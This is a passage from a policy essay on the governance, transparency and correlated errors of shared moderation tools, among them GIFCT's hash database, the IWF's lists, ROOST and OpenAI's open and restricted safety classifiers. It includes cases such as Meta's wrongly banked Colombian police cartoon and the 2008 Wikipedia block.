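Five companies that were not GIFCT members lost access to the database in the transfer. A company that loses access receives no new entries or corrections and can no longer add or dispute anything. Whoever controls admission to a central database can take away all the other powers at once.

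The transfer also answered one criticism in an outside assessment. In December 2020, GIFCT commissioned the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to assess its effects on human rights, and GIFCT published the full assessment in July 2021. BSR found that GIFCT was often one step removed from any harm, because its members are the ones who remove posts and close accounts. BSR still saw risks to free expression, privacy, equal treatment and people's ability to get wrong decisions corrected, and it made 47 recommendations.

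In 2022, GIFCT reported that it had adopted a human rights policy and written human rights commitments into its other governing documents. It listed about 20 more recommendations as in progress. It had also introduced an annual review of whether members still met the criteria, in response to a recommendation that it create a way to expel those that didn't.

Some recommendations became weaker when GIFCT carried them out. BSR recommended publishing summaries of the minutes of board and advisory committee meetings. GIFCT responded that its board, staff and advisory committee now shared minutes with one another. BSR also wanted the committee to publish an annual statement on GIFCT's performance, and GIFCT answered that the committee would submit one to the board. GIFCT's report for 2024 includes a public letter from the committee's chair at the time, Ghayda Hassan, but it mostly praises GIFCT's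 work.

Other changes took years. BSR had recommended expanding the board beyond the founders, and the first elected members took their seats for 2026. At the end of 2022, a proposal to develop, with outside participation, measures of how companies use the database was still waiting for discussion.

BSR has praised GIFCT's progress, but by 2022 it was also advising GIFCT on carrying out the recommendations, and it later trained GIFCT's members. Its praise therefore counts for less than a second independent assessment would. BSR also pointed out that the companies with the highest risk of terrorist activity may benefit most from membership, yet the admission criteria favor companies that already have policies and staff to deal with it.

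### When a nonprofit judges the images

The IWF holds more of the powers itself, since its own staff assess the images and check one another's work. They added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025, according to the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*. GIFCT has to rely on moderators at many companies, who work under different rules. Someone who disputes an entry on the IWF's list has one organization to ask, and its staff are trained to reassess the image.

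NCMEC falls somewhere between the two, since it has its own analysts but also takes hashes from platforms. For both nonprofits, criminal law determines much of what belongs in each category. Their staff still judge age and severity, but they don't have to decide whether a group is a terrorist organization or a resistance movement.

Human assessment costs money, and its funders can become as influential as a board. The IWF set up a dedicated team in 2021 to assess images and videos. According to the IWF, the child-safety nonprofit Thorn funded the team at first, followed by the British Home Office as part of a partnership with the government's database of abuse images. Few people object to a government paying for work on child abuse images, but there would be much more concern if it paid a team to decide which political videos were terrorist propaganda. This is one reason GIFCT couldn't simply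 copy the IWF's model.

### ROOST and the companies behind it

ROOST began at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. Its founding partners include Discord, OpenAI, Google, Roblox, several foundations and one individual, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. ROOST's initial funding averages nearly $7 million a year, about twice what GIFCT received from its members in 2024.

Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, chaired ROOST's board when the organization launched. He was not on what ROOST called its inaugural board, which it announced in December 2025. François's *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance* lists seven directors, including Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, and Angela Lungati, who runs the open-source nonprofit Ushahidi. Only one director, Vincent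 Courson of Google, works for one of the four founding companies. That makes ROOST's board much more independent of its corporate donors than GIFCT's, although the donors can still decide whether to renew their funding.

ROOST decides which models become partners in its Model Community. It looks for models that are free to obtain, run on any platform and have been further trained for safety work. Partners must also release them without restricting commercial use or what users do with the outputs. ROOST explains that many platforms are businesses, and that some must report what they find, such as child abuse material. A license that restricted the outputs could interfere with such reports.

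OpenAI was the first partner. Zentropi, Mistral, Musubi and Roblox have since added their own models. Zentropi, Mistral and Musubi are not among ROOST's founding partners, so there's no sign that a company has to fund ROOST to have its model accepted. A developer whose model doesn't qualify can still take part in the community and release the model elsewhere, but it doesn't get the promotion, documentation and integration work that ROOST offers partners.

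Published policies come from a wider group. ROOST invites anyone to contribute a policy pack, and the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online, has contributed one on that subject. Where a policy is kept affects who can change the original. *OpenAI's Teen Safety Policy Pack*, a post by ludovic-openai on ROOST's forum, directs developers to OpenAI's own repository for its teen safety policies, so OpenAI controls the version that most people will find, though anyone can publish a different one.

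ROOST appoints the first maintainers of the software it hosts, and they decide which changes to accept. Its board appoints a committee that sets the software's technical direction. ROOST can replace a maintainer and has "ultimate administrative control" over the repositories, according to its *Project Roles*. These powers don't give ROOST control over what a partner's model learned, because the developer chose the training examples before the model reached the community.

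Roblox, for example, trained its voice classifier on more than 300,000 hours of its own voice chat, and the classifier scores speech in eight categories taken from Roblox's rules, according to ROOST. One category, dating and romantic content, makes sense for a game platform with many young users, but a dating app would have to ignore that score. If the app needed a category for romance scams, it would have to train the model to recognize them.

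### What the license gives away

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Roblox's voice classifier and Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B all use the Apache 2.0 license. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute a model under this license, including in a product they sell. Anyone who redistributes it must pass on the license and copyright notices and mark any files they changed, but no one has to publish their modified version. The license is irrevocable, so OpenAI can stop offering gpt-oss-safeguard but can't withdraw the rights of a platform that has already downloaded it and keeps to the terms.

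This removes the power that the five companies faced in 2022, because nobody can cut off a platform that runs its own copy. But the license doesn't oblige OpenAI to share its training data, fix mistakes or release another version. Users have no vote on what future releases contain, although OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* says the company, as a ROOST partner, has committed to taking user feedback into account and working with the community on those releases.

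Some companies control who can use the classifiers they give away. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a free classifier for detecting previously unseen child abuse images. Organizations have to apply for access, and they must have a way to review what it flags and report it to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). Such a tool warrants care, since an abuser with unrestricted access could use it to test which images escape detection. But the approval process works much like admission to a hash database, and a platform that OpenAI turned down would have to find another tool.

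### Whether the freedom to copy replaces governance

ROOST argues that users can check its control because they can fork its software, which means copying it and developing it separately. If this also holds for models, it matters less who sits on ROOST's board or how OpenAI makes decisions. A platform that dislikes the next version of a model can keep the old one or change it, whereas a GIFCT member that dislikes the database's direction has no right to take its 2.3 million hashes and start a rival.

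Much of this is also true for small platforms that use policy-reading models, because they can change the categories without OpenAI's agreement. They can also switch to another model. The risk of losing users to a competitor probably puts more pressure on a developer than the risk of a fork.

Companies with enough data and engineers build on one another's models. Roblox made its classifier for personal information by further training XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a language model that Facebook's researchers had released years earlier. Roblox can keep using its classifier whatever Meta now decides about the original model.

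Most small platforms are in a different position. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes teams that would have to build safety tools "with engineers they don't have". Kyodo, a messaging app whose users have sent over 700 million messages, relied on ROOST's community for help setting up Coop, ROOST's free software for reviewing content. A model is harder to modify than ordinary software like Coop, and ROOST points out that developing one takes sensitive training data and a lot of computing power.

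Code can need a lot of work before other organizations can use it, as Coop's history shows. ROOST bought the technology from a startup called Cove in July 2025, with money from philanthropic donors. Cove had run it as a hosted service, and ROOST needed several months to make it usable by organizations that wanted to run it themselves. More than 50 people have since contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). Volunteers can also write policies and report errors for a model, but correcting what it learned takes labeled examples, which platforms often can't share because they contain users' messages or illegal material.

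The shortage of data is a particular problem for users of gpt-oss-safeguard, because OpenAI recommends the model to developers with too few samples to train their own classifiers. The platforms with the most reason to adopt it are therefore among the least able to retrain it. They can keep an old version indefinitely, but doing so won't correct any errors it makes, such as misreading a dialect.

Not every platform needs to maintain its own fork, which partly answers the objection. One university or company could correct a model and publish the result for everyone. Users can also persuade the original developer to make changes. Roblox improved Sentinel, its tool for finding patterns of grooming across many messages, after feedback from ROOST's community. Version 2.0 is easier to install, lets platforms test it on their own labeled data and shows reviewers more clearly why it flagged a case.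 But Roblox was free to ignore the feedback. A small GIFCT member can vote for two board seats, which gives it more formal influence than a platform gets by downloading gpt-oss-safeguard.

The freedom to copy is a good substitute for a say in governance if a platform wants different rules or a different model. It helps much less if the platform needs changes to what the model learned and can't make them itself. In its post on gpt-oss-safeguard, Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, called for governance beyond corporate stewardship, with shared risk taxonomies and public registries of community-developed safeguards.

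The choice of defaults would still matter even with better models. Coop has built-in connections to free detection tools from Google and OpenAI, two of ROOST's founding partners, and to Meta's hash-matching system. A platform can connect other tools, but a small team without engineers will probably use the built-in ones. That team would also need someone else to maintain a corrected model for it. This could well be ROOST, in which case it would matter a great deal who funds ROOST and sits on its board.

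## What outsiders can check

People who have no say in how a shared tool develops may still be able to inspect it. How much they can learn depends on which parts are open. The rules, the entries or weights, the data behind them, the error rates and the effects on users can each be made public without the others.

Suppose a journalist wants to know whether GIFCT's database could lead platforms to remove a news photograph of a bombing. GIFCT publishes its taxonomy, so the journalist can learn that the database covers content glorifying attacks, but not whether a member has listed this photograph. If GIFCT let the journalist search the hashes, a match would mean that the list contains something similar, which could be the photograph itself or a propaganda poster that reuses it. Someone with the originally hashed file could check this one entry, but finding out whether such mistakes are common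 would require an error rate from a proper sample. Even then, the journalist wouldn't know whether any platform had removed the photograph.

| | GIFCT's database | gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Public taxonomy | Each platform's own policy, which it may or may not publish | Categories defined in a public document |
| Entries or weights | Open to members that sign an agreement | Open to anyone | Access by approval |
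| Data behind them | With the member that added the hash, if it still has the original | Not public | Public in outline only |
| Error rates | No figures from a random sample | Anyone can measure them on test data | Figures from OpenAI's own tests |
| Effects on users | Members' general removal figures | Known only to each platform | Known only to each platform |

### The complaints about GIFCT

GIFCT published its first transparency report in July 2019, when the database held just over 200,000 distinct hashes. Glorification of terrorist acts accounted for 85.5% of the content, recruitment and instruction for 9.1%, graphic violence for 4.8%, footage from the Christchurch attacker for 0.6%, and imminent, credible threats for 0.4%.

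The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, found this breakdown worrying. In *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism’s ‘Transparency Report’ Raises More Questions*, published by Just Security, it pointed out that the largest category, glorification, was among the vaguest, and that the category nearly everyone would agree on was one of the smallest. GIFCT defined glorification to include content that praises or condones an attack after the fact. A moderator could apply that definition to a post expressing sympathy for a political cause, or to a news report.

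Outsiders could not tell from the percentages whether moderators had done so, because a propaganda video and a wrongly listed news clip would both count toward the 85.5%. The Brennan Center therefore asked for ongoing third-party audits of error rates and suggested letting credentialed researchers see the content behind the hashes. It also wanted each member to disclose whether it removed matches automatically and how many posts it took down.

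In February 2020, the Association for Progressive Communications and 14 other groups wrote to GIFCT's four founding companies. The signatories included Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses. A common defense of the database was that it holds only hashes and so contains nothing for outsiders to review. The groups replied that this made the problem worse, because companies were sharing a resource for removing content that nobody could objectively evaluate. Outsiders couldn't find out whether the database caught lawful speech or led platforms to destroy evidence of war crimes.

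In their letter, the groups asked GIFCT to accept an external audit of the content, with GIFCT or its members keeping a continually updated repository of the material the hashes represent so that an audit would be possible. They also said that showing information to GIFCT's new advisory committee would not be enough, and declined to apply for seats on it. In July 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Tech Firms Counterterrorism Forum Threatens Rights* (2020), 15 groups took their concerns to GIFCT's new executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen.

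Emma Llansó worked on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had signed the February letter. In Techdirt's *Content Moderation Knowledge Sharing Shouldn't Be A Backdoor To Cross-Platform Censorship* (2020), she mentioned the database's opacity as part of a broader case against a single standard for online speech. Early drafts of a European Union regulation had cited the database as an example of the measures platforms should take. If legislators required such measures, platforms might have to rely on a list that neither they nor their users could audit. The legal scholar Daphne Keller made a similar criticism in Stanford CIS's *The Future of Free Speech Online May Depend on This Database*, calling the system "totally opaque" and objecting that it applied rules that were not the law.

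### Reasons for keeping entries closed

Organizations that run shared databases have serious reasons not to open them. BSR also assessed Lantern, the Tech Coalition's program for sharing signals. It warned that transparency could help abusers manipulate the system and could expose participating companies to legal scrutiny, which might discourage them from taking part. Transparency could also attract governments that want to force companies to share information about their users.

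The worry that publication helps abusers applies mainly to the database's entries. Someone who can check files against a list can keep altering a file until it no longer matches. Publishing an error rate, or the number of posts members removed after a match, helps an evader much less.

The law also limits what a database operator can show. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, so neither NCMEC nor the IWF could put the originals in a public archive. For terrorist content, the permanent repository that the 15 groups wanted would conflict with the privacy laws that limit how long GIFCT's members can keep originals.

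That repository would also make government pressure more likely. Hashes do little to help an investigator find out who posted a video, and governments have no access to GIFCT's database. GIFCT reported in 2022 that it had received no formal government requests for data from the database over the previous year. Governments would be far more tempted by a collection of the original posts, especially if it included details of the accounts that uploaded them.

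Controlled access would meet some of these objections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Platform Accountability Through Digital Poison Cabinets* describes the German *Giftschrank*, a locked library section where accredited researchers could read material that censors considered unfit for the public but did not want to destroy. A similar archive of removed posts would keep the material away from people trying to evade detection, though a court could order its keepers to hand over posts. Auditors could reduce that risk by drawing a sample from members' existing records, judging it and publishing the results without keeping the posts.

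None of these objections is a good reason to withhold error rates. Participants in an October 2025 discussion, described in Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), called for reports that go beyond aggregate numbers and explain how operators make decisions and handle errors, and when they accept government requests. One participant thought that refusing to share hashes would probably create greater human rights risks than sharing them, particularly for children. That is a good argument for having the databases, but they still need to be audited.

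### What GIFCT has disclosed since

GIFCT now publishes much more about the database's composition. At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). The count of distinct items is more informative. Content from the attackers in Udaipur, who released a video of the killing, accounts for 119,764 hashes, or about 5% of the database.

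The report also names the members that have connected or are connecting to the database. X is no longer among them. It left GIFCT in 2025 to focus on its own safety work, so The Final Boss was right about its departure.

About 92% of the hashes now have a label for the behavior shown in the content. Glorification makes up 75.6% of these labels, down from 85.5% in 2019 but still by far the largest category. The Brennan Center's objection therefore still applies to most of the database. A reader can see how many hashes members have labeled as glorification, but not what kind of content they considered glorification.

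The Brennan Center had also asked for a breakdown by terrorist organization, partly because it suspected that the database focused on Islamist groups. In 2022, GIFCT published figures for ideology instead. Of the hashes with an ideology label, 96.56% were labeled Islamist extremism, which GIFCT attributed to the years when the database covered only groups on a UN sanctions list. This is consistent with that suspicion, but members had given an ideology label to only 0.05% of all hashes, or about a thousand out of 2.1 million, so outsiders can infer little about the rest of the database.

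The incident labels are better evidence that the focus has broadened. By the end of 2025, content from the attackers of the Christchurch mosques and a synagogue in Halle, Germany, accounted for 123,030 hashes, about 5% of the total. But a few widely copied videos can produce many hashes, so that share doesn't show how the distinct items divide among ideologies.

#### The 2022 sampling exercise

In 2022, GIFCT, which has no access to the originals, asked several members to check a random sample of hashes they had added themselves. The members sampled three groups:

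- hashes of content from organizations on the UN sanctions list
- hashes from attacks that had activated GIFCT's crisis protocol
- hashes whose label or inclusion another member had disputed

The members reported no significant quality errors. They found a very small number of wrong labels and an even smaller number of hashes that didn't belong in the database, which they corrected or removed. Most labeling problems came from overlapping categories. An attacker's manifesto, for example, can both glorify violence and recruit followers, and two experts at the same company might label it differently. The hashes that didn't belong all had some connection to terrorist or violent extremist material but fell outside GIFCT's taxonomy, and spotting them took close knowledge of the subject.

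This was a useful internal check, but it didn't meet the demand for an external audit. The companies were reviewing their own decisions, probably under the same policies that had produced them. If a company's moderators habitually treated a certain kind of protest video as glorification, its reviewers might well do the same. GIFCT's account also leaves out the sample sizes and the number of errors, so readers can't work out what "very small" means. For some hashes, the company no longer had the original, so nobody could check them.

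One result suggests that the members looked carefully. They found slightly more errors among hashes that had received feedback from another company than among the rest, as you would expect if companies tend to comment on doubtful entries.

#### Feedback from other members

At the time of the 2022 report, members had given feedback on 34,014 of one another's hashes, or 1.63% of the database. Those hashes represented about 9,000 distinct items. The feedback supported the listing in 94% of cases and disputed it in 6%, or about 2,000 hashes.

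Outsiders can't reliably estimate the database's error rate from these numbers. The disputed hashes make up less than 0.1% of the whole database, but using that as the error rate would treat the 98% of hashes that nobody commented on as correct. Applying the 6% rate to the whole database would give about 126,000 bad hashes, which is no more reliable, because members tend to give feedback when something looks questionable, and GIFCT says that disputes often reflect differences between company policies. Mistakes can also go unreported, because a company that removes matches automatically may never look at them. GIFCT warned against extrapolating from these figures.

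Coverage has barely improved since then. GIFCT put it at about 2% at the end of both 2024 and 2025. In both reports, GIFCT described the vast majority of the feedback as positive but gave no percentage, which is less precise than its reporting in 2022.

A modest random sample would be far more informative. If outside reviewers examined 3,000 of the 408,000 distinct items at random and found 30 mistakes, they could estimate the error rate at 1%, with a likely range of about 0.6% to 1.4%. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%, or about 400 items in the database. They would need to sample items instead of hashes, because about 150 of 3,000 random hashes would come from the Udaipur attackers' content. They should also report separately how many items had no surviving original.

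#### The START review

In 2024, researchers from START, a consortium that studies terrorism, led a review of the database for GIFCT. They held several sessions with member companies and with experts from six government and civil society organizations. The review covered the state of the database, how members used it, how well it worked and whether its taxonomy was suitable. GIFCT doesn't mention any inspection of the hashed content in its description, so the review seems to have been an outside assessment of the system more than an audit of its entries.

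START recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT (2025) said it would carry out recommendations throughout that year. The hash-sharing chapter of its 2025 report doesn't list which ones it has implemented. GIFCT took up the finding that obstacles kept members from giving feedback, but feedback stayed at about 2%, so it has not yet solved that problem. It planned to bring members together in 2026 to discuss further improvements, including ways to share web addresses and analyze audio.

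### Lantern's layers of transparency

Lantern is harder to open to inspection than GIFCT's database because Lantern's signals can include account details. Publishing them would expose people a company suspects of exploiting children, including any it suspects wrongly.

BSR proposed that the Tech Coalition share some information about Lantern publicly and some only with a selected group. The Tech Coalition already publishes the number of signals and the names of participating companies. The selected group could, for instance, examine how companies decide that an account is suspicious enough to share, without seeing the signals themselves. Restricting such details to this group would give offenders less information about how to avoid detection.

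The civil society groups that wrote to GIFCT's founders would probably not be satisfied with this. They had already rejected disclosure only to an advisory committee, because the companies' decisions affected people around the world. Layered transparency works better if the Tech Coalition doesn't choose all the members of the inner group, and if that group can publish its conclusions even when the evidence must stay confidential.

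It would still do little to help someone who loses an account because of a wrong signal. The Global Network Initiative notes that people affected by these systems may receive no explanation and have no way to challenge the decision. The account holder might not know that Lantern was involved, even if an assessor knows that its procedures are generally sound.

### Checking lists of child abuse images

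Lists of child abuse images also attracted early complaints about opacity, as Douek notes in her essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In 2008, the IWF mistakenly listed an album cover, so internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page. Anyone who tried to read the page could notice that something was wrong, whereas usually only the uploader can notice when a platform blocks an upload because of a hash match.

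An independent audit of such a list requires legal supervision, but it is simpler in one way than an audit of GIFCT's database, because the auditor can work with one organization instead of asking two dozen companies to find their originals.

The IWF's second team of assessors provides an internal check that should catch many individual errors. It is less likely to catch a mistake in how the organization applies the law, because both teams follow the same guidance. Outside reviewers would add most if they judged a random sample before seeing the IWF's grades. A platform that blocks every match most needs to know what share of the sampled entries are not illegal at all. Disputes about an image's severity matter less to the platform, although they might matter to a court.

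Accidental matches depend on each platform's matching threshold, so even a perfect audit of the database entries wouldn't cover them. Measuring them requires data from the platforms.

### What open weights reveal

Researchers can run far more tests on an open-weight classifier than on a closed hash database. Zhang and colleagues found, without needing OpenAI's permission, that gpt-oss-safeguard struggled with exceptions in long policies, and Zentropi could compare the model with its competitors. Other researchers can download the same weights and repeat either test to check for mistakes.

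An open model is useful to outsiders mainly because anyone can give it a post and see the result. Access to the parameters helps less, because a person would learn no more about how the model classifies posts from reading its 120 billion parameters than about the database from reading its 2.4 million hashes.

A hash database could offer some of the same benefit without publishing its entries. A news agency, for example, could submit its archive of war photographs and learn whether any matched. This would test for one important kind of mistake without requiring anyone to preserve the originals behind the hashes. But people trying to evade detection could use the same service to check whether altered propaganda still matched, so GIFCT would have to approve users and limit their searches.

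Researchers can't tell from open weights what data a model was trained on. Suppose they find that gpt-oss-safeguard misjudges reclaimed slurs. The people who labeled OpenAI's training examples might have treated every slur as hateful, or the examples might have included too few reclaimed uses. Correcting the labels would fix the first problem, while the second would require more such examples. Researchers can measure the error, but they can't tell which explanation is right. They also can't rule out that OpenAI trained the model on examples from a public benchmark, which would inflate its score on that benchmark.

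Outsiders also can't tell from the weights what happens to users whose posts are flagged. Two forums could run the same model with the same policy and get the same flags. If one sends flagged posts to moderators and the other deletes them immediately, a mistake by the model will have very different consequences. Someone whose post is deleted can't try to reproduce the decision without knowing which model and policy the forum used.

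OpenAI doesn't automatically learn about these mistakes either, because each platform runs its own copy of the model. GIFCT's feedback tool covers only a small part of the database, but it shows every participating member other companies' feedback on a hash. Users of gpt-oss-safeguard can report problems to ROOST's community, but if a platform overrules the model without reporting it, no one else has a record of the decision.

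### OpenAI's model card

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach with its November 2026 classifier for child abuse images. The company restricts access to the model but published a model card, a document that describes how a model works, what it is for and how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a first for a field where platforms have relied on a few opaque classifiers.

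The card describes the model's architecture and categories and gives basic information about its training and test data. Through a partnership with NCMEC, OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on material from past cases under controlled access. The card reports how precision changes as recall rises and breaks down performance by the estimated age, race and sex of the people in the images.

That breakdown showed that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap of at least 23 percentage points unless the test included very few images tagged as Black. Even with only 100 of them, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

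The result doesn't explain why the gap exists. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance. The classifier might handle darker skin badly, the images with that tag might differ in lighting or quality, or the training data might have included too few of them. More balanced training removed the dialect gap in the image-prompt filter that Kim and colleagues studied, but it would help here only if a lack of examples is the main cause.

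Rodriguez and colleagues argue that platforms need this kind of information to set thresholds and decide when a person should review an image. For example, a platform that knows about the gap could lower its threshold and assign more moderators to check the additional flags. The information also helps developers see what to improve and research funders see where work is needed. The article also cites evidence from other areas of image recognition that greater transparency reduced racial bias.

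Camille François, who co-wrote the article, helps lead ROOST, and OpenAI is one of ROOST's founding partners, so the article's praise isn't completely disinterested. But the article prominently reports the model's worst result and says that OpenAI should investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. Its main argument, that a platform can't allow for a weakness it doesn't know about, also holds regardless of who makes it.

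The paper goes further and describes the card as providing the critical information needed to use such a system as effectively as possible. But a photo-sharing app would also need its own measurements. Precision on NCMEC's past cases won't carry over to the app because the base rate is different, so the app would have to review its own flags to measure precision. To estimate how much the classifier misses, it would also need to check a sample of the images that the classifier passed.

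Publishing the card also puts OpenAI at a disadvantage. Other developers could have the same racial gap or a larger one, but outsiders can't know because those companies don't publish comparable figures. A careless buyer might choose a competitor because nobody has reported a problem with it. Rodriguez and colleagues identify fear of criticism and legal liability as a major reason companies avoid disclosure, and OpenAI's experience could worsen that fear if critics single it out for being the only one to publish.

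Almost no outsider can repeat OpenAI's test, since the images are illegal to possess. NCMEC already has the material. If it ran the same test on several companies' classifiers and published the results, platforms could compare the classifiers without relying on each developer's own figures. The comparison would also need data from other countries. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on the British government's database of abuse images to perform differently, and a test based only on NCMEC's cases could favor models trained on similar ones.

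## How a shared mistake spreads and gets corrected

A correlated error is a mistake that many platforms make together because they rely on the same list, model or policy. An audit can establish how often a hash list or classifier is wrong, but the error rate doesn't show whether platforms are making the same mistakes. A tool with a low error rate can still cause correlated errors if many platforms use it, while ten platforms that each use their own poor tool can make many unrelated mistakes.

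Suppose someone posts a harmless picture on ten platforms, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly removing it. If they err independently, the chance that all ten leave it up is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one removes it is about 18%. If all ten follow one shared verdict, either all of them remove it or none of them do.

| | Independent errors | One shared verdict |
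|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one platform removes the picture | 18% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten remove it | Practically zero | 2% |
| Expected number of wrongful removals | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Across 1,000 such pictures, both arrangements produce about 200 wrongful removals. With independent errors, these are spread over about 183 pictures, nearly all of which remain available on eight or nine of the ten platforms. With a shared verdict, 20 pictures are removed from all ten platforms and the other 980 stay up on all of them. A shared tool that was twice as accurate would halve the number of wrongful removals, but 10 pictures would still be missing from every platform.

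### One wrong entry in Meta's image bank

A case from Colombia shows how far a single wrong entry can spread, although it involved one company's internal bank of hashed images rather than a database shared by several companies.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police, showing three officers beating and kicking someone on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" (baton and kick). Sixteen months later, Meta removed it because it matched an image in a bank meant for images linked to criminal organizations. A human reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake, according to *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation. Two reviewers are supposed to agree before an image enters that bank, so either both were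 wrong or the safeguard failed.

Meta's software then removed identical copies. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 times, or 98%. But the entry stayed in the bank after the successful appeals and could trigger more removals. The user whose case reached the Board was apparently one of the five who lost. The reviewer in that appeal dropped the original reason for the removal and decided instead that the cartoon broke the rule on inciting violence. Meta later said that both decisions were wrong.

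The removals and successful appeals triggered Meta's system for catching such mistakes, which alerted its engineers around the time the user lost the cartoon. But the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board brought up the case. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts only after that. Meta barred the Board from publishing how many copies the software removed, but the number could be far higher than 215, since many people never appeal.

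The Board recommended that Meta recheck banked images when many users win appeals, set time limits for removing wrong entries, and publish the banks' error rates for each policy. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, gives the company's answers. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a group of matching images after a few successful appeals so someone can recheck them. Harmless images then go into an "ignore" bank so the software doesn't remove them again. Meta would set separate time limits for each bank. For some established banks, its teams already identify items with high appeal rates within 48 hours.

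Meta declined to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for individual banks could confuse people, partly because a later step in moderation may fix an earlier error. In this case, the later step was the appeal, which corrected 210 individual decisions but not the entry that had caused them.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) had asked Meta to tell users when a removal resulted from a match and to let them appeal the image's inclusion in the bank. The Board's recommendations don't include this. Under such a rule, the first successful appeal could have ended the removals. The organization also pointed out that in early 2022 Meta restored more than 413,000 items that a bug in its matching technology had wrongly flagged. Faulty software can therefore cause correlated errors even when every entry in the bank is correct.

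A shared database would make a mistake like the cartoon harder to notice. If the 215 appeals had been spread evenly over the 24 companies connected or connecting to GIFCT's database, each would have received about nine, perhaps too few to trigger an alert. Douek argues that a shared database also makes it harder for users to get a mistake corrected, because it puts another layer between them and the company that made the decision, even as the mistake's effects grow. GIFCT's members can dispute one another's entries, but they have commented on only about 2% of them.

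### The album cover on Wikipedia

In 2008, the IWF's listing of an album cover affected many companies at once. The IWF had not yet begun hashing images, but it gave British internet providers a list of web addresses to block. On December 5, it added Wikipedia's article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions whose original cover showed a naked girl. Customers of most large providers lost access to the whole article, including the text.

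The block also had a much larger, unintended effect. Providers sent their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few intermediary servers, so huge numbers of people seemed to be using the same few internet addresses. Wikipedia's administrators, who rely on internet addresses to block anonymous vandals, could no longer tell vandals from anyone else. The Register (2008) reported that they therefore barred anonymous editing from most of the country, though people with registered accounts could still edit.

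Every provider used the same list, but the blocking worked better for some than for others. EDRi's *Wikipedia filtered by UK ISPs for cover album picture* attributes most of these differences to the design of the providers' systems. A shared verdict can therefore have very different consequences depending on what each company does with it.

The IWF took the page off its list after four days without saying that it had misjudged the picture. In a statement that appears in ITPro's *IWF does u-turn on Wikipedia 'porn' blacklist* (2008), it maintained that the image was "potentially in breach" of child protection law and said it removed the page because of the picture's age and wide availability. Out-Law News' *Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban* argued that the real mistake was removing the page from the list. One organization's decisions to list the page and then to remove it each took effect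 across most of the country.

The IWF could correct the mistake quickly because it controlled the list centrally and had only one entry to delete. Newspaper coverage within days of the block also helped. By contrast, the cartoon in the Oversight Board's case had only three views when Meta removed it.

### The argument that a classifier would do the same

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. For moderation, the argument that a widely used classifier causes correlated error has four premises:

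1. Many platforms use the same model.
2. The model makes the same mistakes wherever it runs.
3. Platforms act on its verdicts without a check that would catch those mistakes.
4. The same people, or the same kinds of speech, appear on many of those platforms.

Many platforms could plausibly use the same model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) observes that few decision-makers can afford to build their own automated systems, which is certainly true of small platforms. But it is hard to count the platforms using an open model, since they can download it without telling anyone.

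There is good evidence that models repeat their mistakes. *Policy Over Purpose* ran each post through its models three times. Of the five models that explained their decisions, three gave practically identical explanations every time. A person may catch the mistake, but that depends on the platform, and small platforms often have few moderators.

A classifier meets the premise about speech more easily than a hash list does. A wrong hash affects copies of one picture, while a classifier that misreads a dialect can wrongly flag original posts. Someone who writes in that dialect could therefore have a different post removed on each platform.

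#### What carries over from the research on hiring

The theory comes mostly from models of hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms, each hiring one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate left on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. With its own ranking, it might have found someone the algorithm had underrated.

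Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a better algorithm can leave two firms worse off when both use it. Under certain conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

This result doesn't carry over to moderation, because it depends on candidates being scarce. Only one firm can hire a given person, but any number of platforms can leave the same post up, so a more accurate shared classifier does reduce total wrongful removals. Kleinberg and Raghavan's separate concern that a shared algorithm could lock some people out everywhere does carry over. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) developed a measure of this, called outcome homogenization. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, it captures how far systems built from shared components exclude the same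 individuals.

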